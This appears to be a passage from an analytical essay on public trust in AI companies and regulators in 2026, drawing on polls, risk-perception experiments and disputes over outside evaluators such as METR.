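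These questions measure attitudes to AI, and there is less evidence on trust in the companies behind it. In September, 73% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys in Europe and America in which people also distrusted the executives promoting AI. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. None of these findings has a matching measurement from before July. If trust in the companies was already low, there may have been little room for it to fall.

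Other news also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the breach. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and another Anthropic scientist put the chance of such an event within a decade at more than 10%. AI companies were calling for slower development, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. Some of them may have become more worried because they trusted the companies' warnings.

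Pandey's own evidence is mostly about things other than trust. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Nvidia's share price fell after its chief executive left, and new films attacked technology leaders. The votes are a serious sign of discontent, since voting takes more effort than answering a pollster. But people may oppose a data centre because of the noise, and a share price reflects expected profits more than public trust. Pandey also acknowledges that some of the industry's troubles are growing pains.

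Meanwhile, people kept using AI. Quinnipiac reported in March that use was increasing while opinions of it worsened, and Landymore described the same combination in June. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that in October, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. Many people evidently find AI useful and still object to its wider effects. Growing use is therefore poor evidence that the public trusts AI companies, and public anger doesn't reliably signal that people are about to stop using AI.

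Americans were distrustful and worried in the autumn of 2026, probably somewhat more so than in the spring, but these polls don't show a sudden collapse in trust caused by the breach. Americans also don't seem to have given up on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring.

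### Trust in government

Reuters also reported that most people had limited confidence in AI companies' ability to regulate themselves, and that many wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. This demand for regulation doesn't measure trust in regulators, because people may want the government to step in because they distrust the companies and still doubt that it will do the job well. Nine days after the poll ended, President Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of leading AI companies, which left much of the policing to the companies.

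Experiments come closer to measuring trust in public bodies. Longoni and colleagues told 200 people that either an algorithm or an employee at a Pennsylvania police department had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. Participants then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that department also used an algorithm, or a person, for the same task. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person.

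This gap is much larger than in the benefit studies, but the failure may not have caused most of it. People may dislike algorithms handling child abuse cases, even ones that have never failed, and the experiment had no group that could rule this out. In the researchers' analysis, the belief that another failure was likely explained only about a quarter of the gap.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did include good news. They gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the government handled taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, humans did the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and explained the advantages. The rest gave the same advantages and added a risk: that the government would become dependent on AI, that people couldn't properly challenge AI's decisions, or that AI's workings were opaque.

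On a seven-point scale, trust in government averaged 3.21 when humans did the work and 3.71 when participants read only about AI's benefits. Adding a paragraph about any one of the three risks lowered trust below 3.21, so the bad news more than cancelled the good news before it, as Slovic's principle would predict.

Of these studies of AI, this one comes closest to testing the weighting claim, but the test is rough. Wuttke and colleagues did not try to make the benefits and risks equally important, and nobody read about the risks alone. The risk always came last, when it would be freshest in people's minds. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and descriptions of efficient AI would naturally improve the answers to that. The risks were also lasting features of a system, whereas Slovic's principle is strongest for single events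 such as accidents. We can't tell from this experiment how people would react if one of these systems failed.

Governments have already had such failures. Longoni and colleagues mention a system in Michigan that wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud and seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

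Such cases are hard to turn into evidence about trust. The Dutch government resigned during the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave people many other reasons to change their opinion of it. General polls also include very few victims. Michigan has about ten million residents, so a random sample of 1,000 would include only a handful of those wrongly charged. Their trust could stay low for decades while the state average recovered within a year.

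## What could restore trust in AI developers and regulators?

To restore trust, Slovic recommended sharing power with the public to a degree that governments had rarely tried, though he admitted that even this might fail. He did not expect better communication to restore trust, because he thought people's acceptance of a risk manager's explanation depends more on whether they already trust the manager than on how good the explanation is. Where relations were too bad for trust to return soon, he thought a democracy would have to find ways to manage hazards without it.

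Slovic compared the United States with France to show how much trust matters. In the early 1990s, France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about a fifth in the United States. A survey found that the French were about as worried about nuclear power as Americans were, but had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials responsible for it and were more willing to leave decisions to them. The survey can't establish that trust made the difference, because the French also saw a greater need for nuclear power. France is also a poor example for anyone who wants to share decision-making with the public, since it built its reactors under a centralised system that gave the public little say. Slovic argued that the more adversarial American system could not rely on that kind of deference.

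Slovic's evidence for sharing power was the students' high rating of a local board that could close the plant. But when Eiser and White used the same answers to rank the 26 good events by average effect on trust, a local board that could only advise came third, and an on-site government inspector came sixth. Letting outsiders advise or inspect may therefore bring much of the gain in trust, even if they can't shut anything down.

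### Admitting mistakes

Communication may still matter when a manager has something awkward to disclose. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, borrowed four outcomes from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. In a hit, managers respond to a real danger, and in a miss they overlook one. In a false alarm they respond to a danger that turns out not to exist, and in an all-clear they correctly conclude that nothing is wrong. White and Eiser wrote an open and a concealed version of each, and asked people how the eight events would change their trust in a nuclear plant's managers. Eiser and White's working paper gives these averages:

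| Events | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|
| All four handled openly | +0.22 |
| All four concealed | −0.80 |
| Hits and false alarms (managers acted) | +0.37 |
| Misses and all-clears (managers did not act) | about −0.95 |
| Hits and all-clears (managers were right) | −0.19 |
| Misses and false alarms (managers were wrong) | −0.39 |

The working paper gives −1.96 for misses and all-clears, probably a misprint for −0.96. The averages for open and concealed events give a mean of −0.29 across all eight events, as do the averages for right and wrong decisions. For that mean to hold, the figure for misses and all-clears must be about −0.95.

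Whether the managers were right made no statistically significant difference to trust, mainly because people responded well to open false alarms. When managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty, trust rose more than it did after an open hit. Concealed misses reduced trust by far the most. Trust fell much less when managers openly admitted they had been wrong to ignore a corroding tank that then leaked toxic material. Eiser and White report similar results for travel vaccines, computer viruses and new medicines.

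But each participant judged single events, and Eiser and White acknowledge that people may not tolerate a series of false alarms. It can also be hard to tell a false alarm from a success. Bearth and Siegrist point out that when health authorities contain an outbreak, people may decide that the authorities overreacted and trust them less. An AI company that delays a dangerous model could have the same problem, because nobody will see the harm it prevented.

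### When concealment pays

White and Eiser's participants learned about every concealed event. Real managers can hope that nobody finds out, so a large penalty for exposed concealment may not make them honest.

Let *a* be the trust that a manager loses by admitting a failure, *b* the trust lost if people discover that the manager hid it, and *p* the chance that they do. If a secret that stays hidden costs nothing, concealment costs *p* × *b* on average. It costs more than admitting the failure only if

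*p* > *a* / *b*.

Suppose an admitted failure loses 1 unit of public trust and an exposed concealment loses 2.5. Admitting the failure then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above 1/2.5, or 40%. A manager who cares only about public trust and thinks the chance of exposure is 30% does better on average by keeping quiet.

This suggests two ways to encourage disclosure. Inspectors and protection for whistleblowers make exposure more likely, and penalties for concealment make it more damaging. If a fine hurt as much as the lost trust, the total loss from exposure would double to 5 and the threshold would fall to 20%. A manager needs no such pressure to disclose a false alarm, since admitting one can raise trust. But a manager may have other reasons to hide a failure, including lawsuits and the loss of customers, and these raise the threshold.

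### Apologies, denials and promises

Once people know about a failure, the best response seems to depend on whether they blame incompetence or dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants an interview with an applicant for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the alleged cause was poor knowledge of tax rules, but a denial restored more when the applicant was accused of doing it deliberately.

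Diagnosticity can explain this, since an employer learns much more from an admission of fraud than from an admission of a mistake. The result also gives a dishonest manager an incentive to deny everything. Denial is risky, though, because when evidence of guilt emerged later, applicants who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied responsibility.

*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) is one of the few direct tests of the recovery claim, because it tracked trust over repeated rounds of a money game. Participants chose whether to hand money to a partner, who could return some of it. The partner at first behaved selfishly and then became reliable. Trust recovered, and did so faster if the partner promised to change. When the partner had also deceived participants, trust never recovered fully, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour.

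The recovery after merely selfish play fits a suggestion by Eiser and White, who compare people to players of tit for tat. Such players cooperate first and then copy the other side's last move, so they punish a betrayal but soon forgive. The lasting damage from deception supports the recovery claim for one kind of failure. But "never" here means within a short laboratory game, and trust might have kept recovering over months.

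There is less evidence about apologies from machines. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to improve. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. The participants' distrust was reasonable, since the robot kept making mistakes. An apology from a chatbot is weak evidence about its maker, who can easily program one.

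### Who can inspect, publish and stop

Promises from AI companies would mean more if outsiders could check them. Several measures in 2026 were meant to make this possible. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would go further by requiring outside testing and letting the government block risky training.

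| Measure | Who can inspect | Limits on publishing | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local board in Slovic's experiment | The board | None mentioned | The board, by law |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Six METR staff | Anthropic can require some redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and can request delays | OpenAI |
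| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Depend on each company's agreement | The companies |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Would depend on the law | The government |

METR and the other evaluators can tell the public about a danger, but only Amodei's proposal would let anyone outside the company stop the work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Slovic's board gave ordinary people a seat, but none of these measures does. Local votes on data centres come closer to his idea of shared power, but they decide where companies may build, not which models they may train.

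Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's findings. Soon after gaining access, on 5 November, METR published some findings that the company might not have chosen to publicise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

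According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no redactions important to its conclusions except where noted.

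*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what inspectors can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out an uncertainty that readers would have wanted to know about.

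Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a different concern from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

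Independence matters because an evaluator's approval is more reassuring when the evaluator is willing to withhold it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator approves 95% of safe companies. If it also approves 90% of dangerous ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a company is safe by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If it approves only 30% of dangerous ones, its approval more than triples those odds. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR's approval isn't automatic, which may make its later reassurances more believable. However, the disagreement does not answer Gyges's point about revocable access.

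Standing access is also a policy rather than a single event, so it may raise trust more than one favourable report would, but only if the public believes METR sees what matters.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also expose what a company hides. In Slovic's data, rewarding staff for finding problems had the fifth-largest average effect on trust among the 26 good events, just above the government inspector.

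On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

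The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about confidential information, and researchers can break such rules for good reasons. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the investigation. But even a justified dismissal may make other employees more cautious, and if they report fewer problems, the company can hide problems with less risk. OpenAI's agreement with METR and the other assessors, announced about five weeks later, gives evaluators a formal channel, but it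 may not replace what staff would have told them informally.

### Whether trust is the right goal

All these measures could make people trust AI companies more, but that would be a bad result if the companies didn't deserve it. Maggetti (2026) argues in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that distrust is desirable when a system has proved untrustworthy, and that trusting such a system is dangerous because errors go unchecked. A campaign that raised trust without changing anything else would make misplaced trust more common.

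Bearth and Siegrist object to what they call the "trust deficit model", the assumption that falling public trust is a problem to correct and that experts know whom people ought to trust. They warn that risk managers who try to protect trust become defensive. They think this happened in Germany after Fukushima, when politicians facing an election turned against nuclear power partly because they feared losing the public's trust. Trust can also have drawbacks for the public. They cite a review in which people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to prepare for floods and earthquakes.

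They suggest teaching scepticism instead. In one study they describe, people who read simple guidelines for spotting fake news trusted it less and were less likely to share it. They also say there is little evidence that openness about scientific uncertainty increases trust. But a risk manager may have good reason to be open about uncertainty even if trust falls, because openness helps people judge the danger.

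Scepticism works less well when people can't check the evidence. Readers can look up who published a news story, but they can't inspect Anthropic's redacted data. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that trust matters most in such cases, where people know little and have to depend on institutions. Regulators also need people to cooperate. *The role and significance of trust for successful institutional risk communication* argues that without some basic trust, people ignore official instructions and attribute the authorities' decisions to self-interest or a desire for power.

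Maggetti describes a compromise that other scholars call "institutionalised distrust", in which checks and balances assume that both people and AI systems will sometimes fail. This is close to Slovic's hope for institutions that work without trust. They reduce the need to trust an AI company, but people still have to trust whoever does the checking. If people believed neither METR nor the government, METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk would reassure almost nobody. They might be more likely to believe a warning, since people tend to find bad news more believable.
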